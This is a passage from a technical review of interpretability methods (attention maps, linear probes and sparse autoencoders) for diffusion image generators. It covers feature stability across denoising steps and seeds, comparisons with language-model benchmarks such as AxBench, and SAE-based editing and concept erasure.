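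Here $x$ is the prompt's representation, $s(x_C)$ the coefficients for the phrase, and $\lambda$ the strength, which is negative for removal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the text encoder finds features in how that encoder represents a prompt. For "a white goat in front of a red barn", these features may separate "white" from "goat", but they can't show where the goat will stand or how far away the barn will be, because the encoder finishes before the first denoising step, when the layout isn't yet set. Shabalin and colleagues consider these SAEs less likely to reveal the concepts that the image network uses. If steering a text-encoder feature changes the picture, the image network has responded to a different prompt, so the change doesn't show how that network represents the result internally.

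## Do the same sparse features appear across steps, models and training runs?

Researchers train an SAE on activations from particular denoising steps, one layer and one model, starting from random weights. A "goat" feature is more likely to belong to the generator if it reappears when they change something that shouldn't matter, such as those starting weights. Differences in features across steps or models are harder to interpret, because the generator may work differently there or the SAE may have divided up similar activations in another way.

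### A separate dictionary for each step

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did this for three blocks, including the bottleneck, and gave each SAE 5,120 features. The later activations were harder to reconstruct. With 20 active features per patch, the SAE for the block after the bottleneck explained 65% of the variance at the beginning but about 53% at the middle and end.

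Tinaz and colleagues then used the features' object labels to predict where things would appear in the finished picture. For each patch, they converted the labels of the most active features into a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. If the vector was close enough to the one for "goat", the patch counted as goat. They did this for 5,000 new prompts and compared the predicted regions with outlines that vision tools drew on the finished pictures.

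At the very first step, features from the bottleneck gave a mean IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy then rose and had mostly levelled off by the middle of the run. The early result is surprising because the network has made only one pass over pure noise, and its estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable yet. But 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. Marking the whole picture for every noun would give an IoU equal to the object's share of the frame, or 0.26 for an object that fills 26% of it. Guessing each object's usual position would be a stronger baseline. Training an equally good predictor on the model's estimate, as Ghorbani did for body movement, would also help, since a predictor can find things that a person may miss.

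Tinaz and colleagues also edited the features at different stages. To move an object, they added its features in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere. They did this for ten objects and all four quarters. To change the style, they added a single feature across the whole picture, either the one for cartoons, the one for sea and sand, or the one for paintings. They tested the style edits on 1,000 prompts, and the last three columns of the table describe these edits.

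| Stage of the edit | Object in the intended quarter | Style edit succeeded | Gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

A random guess would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time, so layout edits worked well only at the start. Early style edits changed the picture a lot but didn't reliably produce the style. Middle edits produced the style and kept the composition, while late edits changed only small details of texture. The success rates for style look inflated, because any increase in CLIP similarity counted as a success and an unrelated change might pass about half the time. The average gain in similarity is more informative, and it was also highest for middle edits.

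The layout comparison used different edit strengths at different stages, so part of the difference in results may come from the strength. Tinaz and colleagues set it at 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for final ones. They think early edits need a high strength because information bypasses them through the U-Net's skip connections and through the guidance pass without the prompt. The strengths for the style edits were nearly equal.

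Because each stage has its own dictionary, a feature at one stage has no automatic counterpart at another. Tinaz and colleagues matched their three style features across stages by the similarity of their labels. The cartoon feature is number 1,722 in all three dictionaries. If the dictionaries had independent random starts, the chance of this match would be about one in 26 million, so they probably started from the same random values. The other two features have different numbers at each stage. A shared start can make dictionaries look more alike, which also matters for the tests with different seeds below.

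### Following a feature through the run

An alternative is to train one dictionary for all steps and correct for the way activations change. *TIDE* does this by adjusting each activation before the SAE encodes it:

$$h_{\text{mod}} = h\,\big(1+\mathrm{scale}(t)\big) + \mathrm{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and the shift from the denoising step $t$. It is initialized with the weights the diffusion transformer uses to adjust its own activations. If the activations for a goat are three times as large late in denoising as early on, this adjustment lets one "goat" feature cover both. But the same adjustment applies to all features, so it can't fully correct two features that drift in different ways.

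The main experiments used PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks, and a separate SAE for each block. On held-out images, the time adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.944. The simpler change of training the plain SAE on a random sixteenth of the patches raised the similarity more, to 0.962, and adding the time adjustment raised it only to 0.964.

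*TIDE* also measures how much image quality suffers when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. It uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better. PixArt-α scored 7.30 without an SAE, 7.93 with the plain SAE and 7.45 with the time-aware one. But at block 27, which the paper recommends, the plain SAE scored better (7.34 against 7.64). On Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, the time-aware SAE's FID was lower by 0.06 and 0.05. The time-aware adjustment therefore seems to help reconstruction a little in most cases. These scores don't show whether a feature means the same thing at step 2 and step 25.

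The paper also reports features for "far", "near" and "shadow", which would be relevant to the question of depth. To find them, the researchers collected 1,000 images with each property, averaged their activations and looked for the patches most similar to the average. So they started with the property, as one does with a probe, and their evidence is example pictures.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, treat the whole run as one object. For each patch in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they take the bottleneck's updates at six steps spread over the run. An SAE could learn from all six joined together, but much of each activation carries over from the one before, and the SAE would spend its features on that. They therefore fit a linear prediction of each activation from the previous one and keep only the error:

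$$r_i = h_i - (W_i\,h_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose a property appears at the third of six steps with strength 2 and stays at that strength. Its strengths in the raw activations are (0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2). If the prediction at each step is "no change", the first activation and the five errors that follow have strengths (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), and a single feature can record when the property appears. The SAE trains on the first activation and the five errors, and the program can convert each feature back into a series of directions, one for each step.

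The linear predictions alone explain 67% of the variance in the later activations. Removing the predictable part made the features more specific to individual transitions between steps. In the new SAE, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the raw series. The new SAE explained more of the variance in the prediction errors than the raw-series SAE (31% compared with 18%), but less of the variance in the activations themselves (47% compared with 58%).

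To test the timing, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench and switched prompts at one of four steps. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify that step from the differences in feature coefficients, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Dictionary | Correct with all features | Correct with five features |
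|---|---|---|
| Errors, whole run | 45% | 40% |
| Raw activations, whole run | 31% | 33% |
| One dictionary shared by all steps | 35% | 32% |
| Errors, separate dictionary for each step | 63% | 42% |

Early switches change the picture more, so a classifier could identify them fairly well from the size of the change alone. When Yeung and colleagues removed that cue, the error-based SAE rose to 54% and the raw version fell to 27%, close to chance. The separate dictionaries identify the switch best because each of their features belongs to a known step, but for the same reason, nobody can follow one of their features through the run.

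On DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates pictures from class labels, the error-based SAE scored 62% when the classifier was given five features, compared with 54% for a time-adjusted dictionary like that of *TIDE*. The two scored about the same once the size cue was removed. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer of each model and trained each version once. Their encoder also needs activations from the whole run, so it can't predict a layout at the first step as Tinaz and colleagues did. It is suited to studying when something entered the picture, but a dictionary for a single step is more suitable for finding what is readable at that step.

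### Using a dictionary on another model

Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on SDXL Turbo in one-step mode, so the training data included no partly denoised pictures. They then applied the dictionaries to 100 pictures made in four steps, and to pictures made by ordinary Stable Diffusion XL in 20 steps. The explained variance stayed high throughout. The coefficients changed quickly at the start, then were very similar between neighbouring steps for most of the process.

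This fits the finding by Yeung and colleagues that one dictionary shared by all steps can describe a whole run reasonably well. It explained 53% of the variance in the raw activations, not far below the best design. But similarity between neighbouring steps is weak evidence of similarity between distant ones. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If the coefficients turned that far at every step, always in the same plane, they could have nothing in common after five steps. High explained variance also doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning, because the same directions can combine to describe different content.

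SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, which helps explain the transfer between them. Its developers started from Stable Diffusion XL and trained it to work in fewer steps. A dictionary made for either model wouldn't fit FLUX.1, which has a different design and activations of a different length, so Shabalin and colleagues had to train new ones.

The experiments mainly used a layer about halfway through FLUX.1 Schnell, the fast version of the model, with small images and a single denoising step. When the activations were not rescaled, fewer than 1,000 features stayed in use, although those seemed interpretable. The features researchers find in FLUX.1 therefore depend partly on how they prepare the activations.

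Steering by adding a feature usually had the effect suggested by the pictures that activated it most, but only if the prompt was already related to it. An anime-style feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues added features during the first five of seven steps, because adding them at all seven caused visible artefacts. They suggest that a feature in a middle layer has little effect unless earlier layers have prepared a related picture. If so, a FLUX.1 feature may need a particular context to have an effect, even when its decoder direction is the same everywhere.

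### Different layers and training data

In *Revelio*, Kim and colleagues compared layers, steps and models by how well each feature sorts photographs into known categories. They took the ten photographs that activated a feature most, computed the standard deviation of their category numbers, and averaged this over the 1,000 most active features. Lower values should mean purer features. These are the results for nearly clean pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

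| Layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| First block after it | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Second block | 8.6 | 21.3 |
| Third block | 9.7 | 25.6 |

The measure is odd because the category numbers have no natural order. Five photographs of breed 1 and five of breed 2 give a standard deviation of 0.5, while an even mixture of breeds 1 and 37 gives 18, although both features are equally impure. We can still compare the results with chance. A feature that picked pets at random from 37 equally common breeds would score roughly 10, so even the best layer for pets is only a little better than chance. On Caltech-101, random choices from 101 equally common objects would score about 28, so the bottleneck's 9.4 is a much stronger result.

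Kim and colleagues checked the pattern by training classifiers on the activations, and these showed a clear difference between layers for pets too. The classifiers identified the breed in 70% of photographs using activations from the bottleneck and in 89% using those from the second block after it. This is good evidence that breed information is easier to extract from the later block, but weaker evidence about the SAE features, because the classifiers didn't use them. The classifiers also received the full grid of patches, while the SAEs received one average per photograph. Although Kim and colleagues call the classifiers lightweight, these have about 40 million weights, far more than a linear probe.

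The best step also depended on the categories. Features were purest for pet breeds when the pictures were nearly clean, and for Caltech-101 objects when there was somewhat more noise, at step 200 of 1,000. At step 500, the score for Caltech-101 was twice as bad as at step 200.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 had less pure features for pets than version 1.5 (9.7 against 8.6), and a classifier on its bottleneck identified only 57% of breeds. The two versions differ in both training data and text encoder, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. A classifier on the middle of DiT, a transformer, identified 89% of breeds, the same as for Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the SAEs for DiT showed no groups of photographs with similar poses, which were easy to find in the U-Net. SAEs can therefore divide two generators' activations differently even when both contain equally useful information about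 breeds.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs. In a larger one, that general feature may be replaced by separate features for breeds such as poodles and terriers, which is called feature splitting. The network's activations are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from either dictionary how many dog features the network itself has.

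Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the network marks every animal with a direction $a$ and adds a perpendicular direction $g$ for goats, both of length 1. The activation for a goat is then $a+g$. An SAE with features for $a$ and $g$ needs both of them to rebuild it, but an SAE with a combined feature needs only one:

$$a + g \;=\; \sqrt{2}\;\cdot\;\frac{a+g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The combined feature frees a place for another feature under TopK and lowers the older penalty from 2 to 1.41. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "animal" feature is active for every animal except goats. A researcher looking at it might conclude that the network doesn't represent goats as animals, even though the direction $a$ is present for every goat.

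Something similar could explain one of the examples from Tinaz and colleagues. Their predicted region for "church" included the doors and windows midway through generation but not at the end. They suggest that those patches had acquired more specific concepts. This may be right, but a dictionary that absorbed "church" into a "church window" feature would produce the same gaps even if the network still represented the windows as part of the church.

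Tinaz and colleagues also found several features active on the same bowl of food, which might represent different aspects of it, such as "food" and "round". Other features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the SAE uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features. Surkov and colleagues found similar features in SDXL Turbo, where probes could also predict each patch's position very accurately. At least some position features may therefore reflect information in the network.

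### Training the same SAE twice

The random seed determines an SAE's starting weights and often the order of its training data. If the SAE finds features that exist independently of the method, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds, though this is far more than chance would produce, because two random directions in such a large space are rarely similar. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

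They also found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with the older penalty. This is a concern for image generators because Tinaz, Surkov, Shabalin, Kim and their colleagues all used TopK, as did *TIDE*.

Small dictionaries can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with just 15 features five times on another language model, and on average 93% of the features matched between runs. Most dictionaries for image generators have thousands or tens of thousands of features, so neither 30% nor 93% is a safe estimate for them.

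Features that fail to reappear may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features in language models carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones matter little individually, but together they cover regions of activation space that do reappear. Hue could be an example of this in an image generator. If a network represented hue as a circle, one SAE might learn four directions at right angles around it, and another might learn the four directions halfway between those. Each direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its best match in the other SAE, but both sets would describe the circle equally well.

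Two SAEs may learn similar features partly because they started from the same weights. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that takes images and text as input, and reports that 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between runs. More than 99.5% also kept the same position in the dictionary. Independent starts would have shuffled the positions, so the two runs probably began from the same dictionary. If so, the result shows that training is repeatable from that start, which is a weaker claim than that independent runs find the same features. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the advantage of archetypal SAEs, a design others had proposed for its stability, to shared starting weights. Its own training method improved agreement between seeds on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

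### SAEs on untrained networks

Another test is to train an SAE on an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did this with language models whose weights were random. The features could score about as well on automatic naming tests as those from trained models. This may be because text already consists of sparse, recurring elements, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Random networks might also add some sparse structure.

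The same could happen in an image generator. Late in the run, the latent already contains a picture, so an untrained network could pass on patches of blue or sharp edges, and an SAE could turn them into features with sensible names. Shabalin and colleagues note that their naming system might respond to simple characteristics such as colour, but leave testing this to future work. Probes are better at distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones, as Chen and colleagues found with their random-weight baseline.

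Steering needs a trained generator, because an untrained one has no proper pictures to change. A successful edit shows that the generator responds to a direction, but not that an SAE had to learn that direction. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries edited trained language models just as well as fully trained dictionaries did.

It is unclear whether anyone has run either test properly on an image generator. Yeung and colleagues trained only one SAE for each version of their method, so they can't tell how much their features depend on the seed. Training time is not a major obstacle, at least for older models. Tinaz and colleagues needed between 20 minutes and an hour to train each SAE on one graphics card, so repeating one with five independent seeds would take an afternoon. A larger comparison, like Xu and colleagues' survey of 150 SAEs, could also vary the seed.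 To test an untrained network, researchers could give a randomly initialized copy of the model the same noisy latents and compare the names and feature maps. At the first step, this would also show how much of the final layout an SAE could find in the noise alone.

### Dictionaries trained with labels

Researchers who already know which concepts matter can use labels to make the dictionary more predictable. Two methods from 2026, SAEmnesia and CASL, combine an SAE with labels to tie each concept to one feature or direction.

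In general, labels can enter during the SAE's training or after it. During training, a researcher can reserve a feature for each concept $c$ and add a second term to the loss:

$$L = \lVert h-h'\rVert^2 + \mu \sum_c (s_c - y_c)^2$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, $s_c$ is the coefficient of the reserved feature, and $\mu$ sets how much the labels count. For the goat feature, the encoder then works like a probe, while the decoder learns which direction goats add to the activation. This discourages splitting and absorption for the labelled concepts, because the loss now increases if the "animal" feature doesn't activate on a goat. The "animal" feature also has the same index in every run, so researchers can compare its feature maps between steps or models.

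A researcher can fit a linear map from a trained SAE's coefficients to the labels without changing the SAE. If the map gives feature $j$ the weight $w_{cj}$ for concept $c$, one possible direction for the concept is $\sum_j w_{cj} f_j$, where $f_j$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$. Predicting the labels well is only weak evidence that the original dictionary was good. When Korznikov and colleagues predicted labelled properties from a few features, partly random dictionaries scored 0.69 and fully trained ones 0.72.

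Labels also bring back the difficulties of probes, such as mixing up glasses with age. Agreement between two labelled dictionaries is weaker evidence about the network than agreement between two unlabelled ones, because the researcher gave both labelled dictionaries the same target. Only the concepts on the list get a reserved feature. A shadow feature might still appear among the unreserved ones, but labels don't prevent it from splitting or from disappearing when the dictionary is trained with another seed.

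## Which method would find a given feature?

Suppose the prompt is "a woman in a dress" and the generator draws a woman in a red dress, with her shadow on the pavement and a blurred street behind her. The prompt mentions the dress, but not its colour, the shadow or the distance to the street. Each method would have a different chance of finding these four things.

### Four targets in one picture

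The dress is the easiest target for an attention map because the prompt contains the word. How well the map outlines the dress depends on which maps the researcher adds up. In *Diffusion Model is Secretly a Training-free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmenter* (2023), a plain average of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps gave a mean IoU of 61.25%. Giving more weight to the coarser maps improved the outlines a lot, and too much or too little noise made them worse. A more serious problem is that the attention map marks a region for "dress" even if the model draws trousers instead.

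A probe for the dress needs pictures in which someone, or a segmentation tool, has outlined the dresses. It gives a direction, and also a region if the researcher applies it to every patch. But if nearly all the women in the training pictures wear dresses, the probe may learn to detect women's bodies. It would still do well on similar pictures, and the mistake would show up only in pictures such as a dress on a hanger or a woman in a suit.

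An SAE probably has a feature for something as common as a dress, but the researcher has to find it among thousands. One way is to compare which features activate on prompts with and without "dress". *SharedSAE* (2026) describes PEAK, a method from the same year that selects features this way. This can miss the right feature if the SAE has separate features for evening gowns, lace and hems, and the one that looks like "dress" is inactive on the dress in a given image.

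The colour has no attention map because the prompt doesn't include the word "red", and adding the word would also change the picture. A researcher could compute a key for "red" and compare it with the patches, but the result would only show a location. Xiao and Legrady observe that an adjective's map often overlaps the map of its noun, as with "red" and "apple". A bright area on the dress would show where "red" matched best among the available words, and it might look much the same if the dress were orange.

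Colour suits a probe because a program can measure the labels from the pixels. But hue is an angle, so two nearly identical reds might have hues of 5° and 355°. A linear probe that predicts the angle directly has to give very different answers for very similar activations, and its poor score could be mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't encode hue. Fitting one probe to the cosine of the hue and another to its sine avoids this. Both reds then have a cosine of 0.996, and their sines are 0.087 and −0.087.

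With an SAE, it is hard to separate the colour from the dress, as in Xu and colleagues' "red dress" search. The researcher may also be searching the wrong block. Most SAE studies train a separate dictionary for each block, and *SharedSAE* points out that a feature then doesn't keep its identity across blocks. Finding "red" in one dictionary doesn't tell us which feature to look at in another.

The shadow is harder for all three methods. An attention map again needs a word from outside the prompt, and "shadow" may simply match whatever is dark. A probe needs outlines of shadows, which are less common than outlines of objects, although a simulator could supply them. The probe could also learn to find dark patches near people's feet, and would then mark a black rug as a shadow. Only an SAE could find the shadow before anyone thought to look for it. But a feature for dark pavement could easily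 pass for a shadow feature, because many of the pictures that activate it most would contain shadows. A faint shadow also changes the activations only a little, so an SAE limited to ten features per patch may leave it out.

Depth is a quantity, so it is a natural target for a probe, as in the work of Chen and colleagues. Because the street in this picture is blurred, the probe could use blur as an extra shortcut for estimating depth. But shallow focus blurs things very close to the camera as well as things far behind the subject, so a probe that relied on blur would place an out-of-focus flower in the foreground at the back of the scene. An attention map for "background" could outline the street but not show how far away it is.

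An SAE could represent depth with one feature whose coefficient grows with distance, but TopK would make that feature unreliable. It might be active on the far wall and inactive on the dress, where features for cloth, folds and red might take all $k$ places. A researcher would then see a "distant background" feature and no sign that the model encodes the distance to the woman.

### The three methods side by side

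| | Attention map | Probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of candidate features | Words in the prompt, or extra words from the researcher | Properties that the researcher has labelled | A dictionary learned from activations, which the researcher has to interpret |
| Data and training | Only the run that made the picture | Hundreds of labelled pictures or more, and a small model for each layer and step | Often millions of unlabelled activations, usually a dictionary for each block, and some way of naming features |
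| Assumption about storage | A word's content goes where its weight is high | The property varies along one direction or a few | Each activation is a sum of a few directions, and the sparsest description is the meaningful one |
| Result | A place | A direction for reading the property, and a place if applied to every patch | A direction for adding the feature, and a place if applied to every patch |
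| Typical false positive | A region for something the model didn't draw | A shortcut, such as blur for distance | A sensible name for a feature that responds to something else |
| Typical false negative | Something no word describes well | A property stored in a form that a linear model can't read | A property split over several features, absorbed by another, or too faint to get one |

Attention is therefore probably the quickest way to find the dress, and a probe the best way to find the colour and depth. For the shadow, it might make sense to look through an SAE's features first and then train a probe to check the result more strictly. These suggestions are based mostly on how the methods work, and there is little direct evidence to test them against.

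### What comparisons on image models exist?

No study seems to have scored attention maps, probes and SAE features on the same task in an image generator. Most comparisons are within one family of methods, like ConceptAttention's test against ordinary attention maps. Others compare one method with something outside the three. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025), for example, compares Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps with CLIP at matching pictures to captions. The maps do better, by 5% on one benchmark and 2.1% on another, but we can't infer from this how they would compare with a probe.

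Kim and colleagues came closest to comparing SAEs with trained classifiers, using both on the same layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They say that the two analyses agree perfectly, and for pet breeds both do point to the same best layer. For Caltech-101 objects, however, the classifier did best with the second block after the bottleneck, while the SAE features were purest at the bottleneck itself. A researcher who used only the SAE would therefore have looked for those objects in a different layer. The classifier's extra power may explain the disagreement.

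Xu and colleagues compared directions for editing pictures on a benchmark of 1,000 cases, covering 100 target concepts such as colours and materials. Their reference was a direction computed from the activations of both the original picture and a picture with the desired change. A single SAE direction achieved up to 86% of the reference's gain in similarity to the target description, without needing the second picture. This is encouraging for SAEs, but 86% is the best result from several set-ups, and they chose the best edit strength for each case after trying a range. SigLIP 2 both selected the features and scored the edits, so any bias it has could affect both. Neither this benchmark nor RIEBench includes a linear probe.

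### The fuller record from language models

Researchers have made much more thorough comparisons in language models. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering at two layers in each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from automatically generated descriptions of existing SAE features. They had another language model write texts about each concept, and gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples per concept.

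The simplest supervised method was difference-in-means. It subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of those with it:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

The dot product of $w$ with a new text's activations indicates whether the text contains the concept. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference-in-means scored 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940, while the SAE feature whose description supplied the concept scored only 0.695.

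Much of this gap seems to come from the feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the best feature from the same SAE, the score rose to 0.917. The SAE usually had a feature that could detect the concept, but it often wasn't the one whose description matched. However, a classifier that only counted words scored almost as well (0.914), so many of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

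For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on how well it followed the instruction, and on whether it included the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239, SAE features 0.165 and the linear probe 0.098. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier point that the direction for reading a property can differ from the one for changing it. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept didn't improve their steering score (0.157).

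Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, concentrated on detection. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained classifiers on small sets of SAE features chosen using the labels. They then tested whether adding this kind of classifier to five ordinary kinds of probe improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. The SAE classifier was picked for 14 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test score. It also did not consistently help when they reduced the training data, made one answer rare or corrupted some of the labels.

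Their examples show how an SAE can fail without warning. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 after they translated the texts into French. Another separated human writing from ChatGPT's with a score of 0.82, apparently because it responded to punctuation and more of the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop. A third detected Italian subjects very well, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

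One result also favoured SAEs. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single SAE feature did much better than an ordinary probe on the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled. Unlike the SAE, the probe had learned from those labels. The same could happen with depth in pictures, where a probe can learn the mistakes of the tool that labelled its training data. But people could also use an ordinary probe to find many of the mislabelled sentences, so the SAE wasn't needed to notice the problem.

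### The reply of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs, and claim in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. In their tests on the larger Gemma 2 model, SAE features came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, and matched it for several groups of concepts, but still did worse than prompting.

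Jørgensen and Hansen mainly changed how the features were labelled. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag it predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. *AxBench* had sampled its concepts from the automatic descriptions without this kind of selection. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old descriptions, they got low scores similar to the original ones, which suggests that the selection and the new labels raised the scores.

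In one of their examples of a good score, the model had its "alcohol" feature strengthened. It correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response got 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other ratings, or 1.5 overall. With the "China" feature strengthened, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The guide included the concept very well but scored zero because it ignored the question.

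*AxBench* tested how well an SAE steers towards concepts from a broad list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's reply shows that some SAE features steer well if one picks them carefully. Their concepts may also be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. They argue that easier concepts wouldn't fully explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the rating for the concept alone. But they took the LoRA score from *AxBench* and did not rerun LoRA or difference-in-means on their own concepts, so their claim to beat simple baselines is still weak. They also failed to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 well with the same approach.

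Another difference, they say, is that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features. But the *AxBench* paper reports choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably explains less than they suggest.

### Would the same hold for images?

The result most likely to carry over to image models is that finding the right feature in an SAE is a large part of the problem. Features in image SAEs also have vague or wrong names, and a few labelled pictures might help more in finding the right one than a better description. The ranking of the methods is less likely to carry over, because SAE features beat plain activation steering for most kinds of edit on RIEBench, whereas difference-in-means beat SAE features on *AxBench*.

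The tasks also differ. A passage about baseball usually contains words like "pitcher", but no list of words identifies the depth of a scene. *AxBench* required only one answer per text, while a useful dress or shadow feature has to be active on the right patches. Prompting is also a less complete alternative for images. The prompt "a woman in a red dress" may well produce a red dress, but it often changes the woman and the street too, and it is hard to specify the depth of every patch in words.

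Tests on image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors but don't generate pictures, give mixed results. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* compares linear classifiers trained on SAE features with ones trained on the original vectors. With Meta's DINOv2 encoder, SAE features raised accuracy from 83.2% to 83.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 58.2% to 61.8% on deliberately difficult ones, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects. With an older encoder, ResNet, SAE features were worse on all five test sets. The drop on artistic pictures resembles the "living room" feature's failure in French, and a dress feature learned from photographs might likewise miss a painted dress.

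## Does changing a found feature change the image as intended?

A feature that is active on every dress shows a researcher where the dresses are. To remove a dress or turn it red, the researcher has to change the activations and continue generating the image from them. The result might be a red dress, no visible change, or a grey smear. Most of the evidence on whether such edits work as intended comes from SAE features, which researchers usually edit in one of two ways.

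### Adding a direction or rescaling a feature

The simpler edit, which Surkov and colleagues used on SDXL Turbo, adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at the chosen patches, so that $h' = h + \alpha f_j$.

The other edit passes the activation through the SAE. The program encodes it into coefficients $s$, multiplies the coefficient of feature $j$ by a factor $m$, decodes the changed list $s'$ and puts the result in place of the original activation. The original is the reconstruction plus an error, $h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b + e$, so what the program writes back is

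$$W_{\text{dec}}\,s' + b \;=\; h + (m-1)\,s_j f_j - e.$$

The middle term is the intended change. The last term is a side effect that removes from every patch the program processes whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. This includes patches unrelated to the feature, so the picture can change even when $m = 1$.

Researchers can avoid this by adding $e$ back. The edit then becomes $h' = h + (m-1)\,s_j f_j$. Like the simpler edit, this adds a multiple of $f_j$, but the multiple depends on how active the feature was at each patch. With $m = 0$, a patch where the coefficient was 2 loses exactly $2f_j$, and a patch where the feature was inactive doesn't change. The simpler edit adds the same amount to every chosen patch, whether or not the feature was active there.

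### Erasing styles and objects

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used rescaling to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from drawing chosen styles and objects. Researchers call this unlearning, although the model's weights stay the same and the edit has to run every time the model makes a picture. Cywiński and Deja tested it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object, which comes with a version of the model fine-tuned to draw them.

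Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE on a block that strongly affects objects and another on a block that strongly affects style, using activations from all 50 denoising steps. Each SAE has 20,480 features, with an average of 32 active per patch. Training used no labels, but the 81,600 training prompts covered all the benchmark's objects and styles. When they trained an SAE on only half of the styles, the method erased those styles in 99.8% of pictures and the styles left out of training in 51%.

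To find the features for a concept $c$, such as bears, the program scores each feature much as RIEBench does, by how much larger its share of the total is in pictures with the concept than in pictures without it. A feature that supplies 5% of the total in pictures of bears and 0.2% elsewhere scores 0.048. A feature for the edge of the frame might supply 6% in both, which would give it a score of zero. The program computes the scores separately for each denoising step and keeps only the highest-scoring features, which gives one feature for a style and about two for an object.

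While the model generates a picture, the program looks for patches where a selected feature is more active than its average over all the pictures. There it changes the coefficient to

$$s_i' = \gamma\,\bar s_i^{\,c}\,s_i,$$

where $\bar s_i^{\,c}$ is the feature's average coefficient in pictures with the concept and $\gamma$ is negative. Suppose a bear feature averages 0.8 in pictures of bears and has a coefficient of 2 at one patch. With $\gamma = -5$, the setting for bears, the new coefficient is −8. The edit therefore does much more than remove the feature. It pushes the activation four times as far in the opposite direction, although the encoder keeps only the highest scores and would hardly ever produce a negative coefficient itself.

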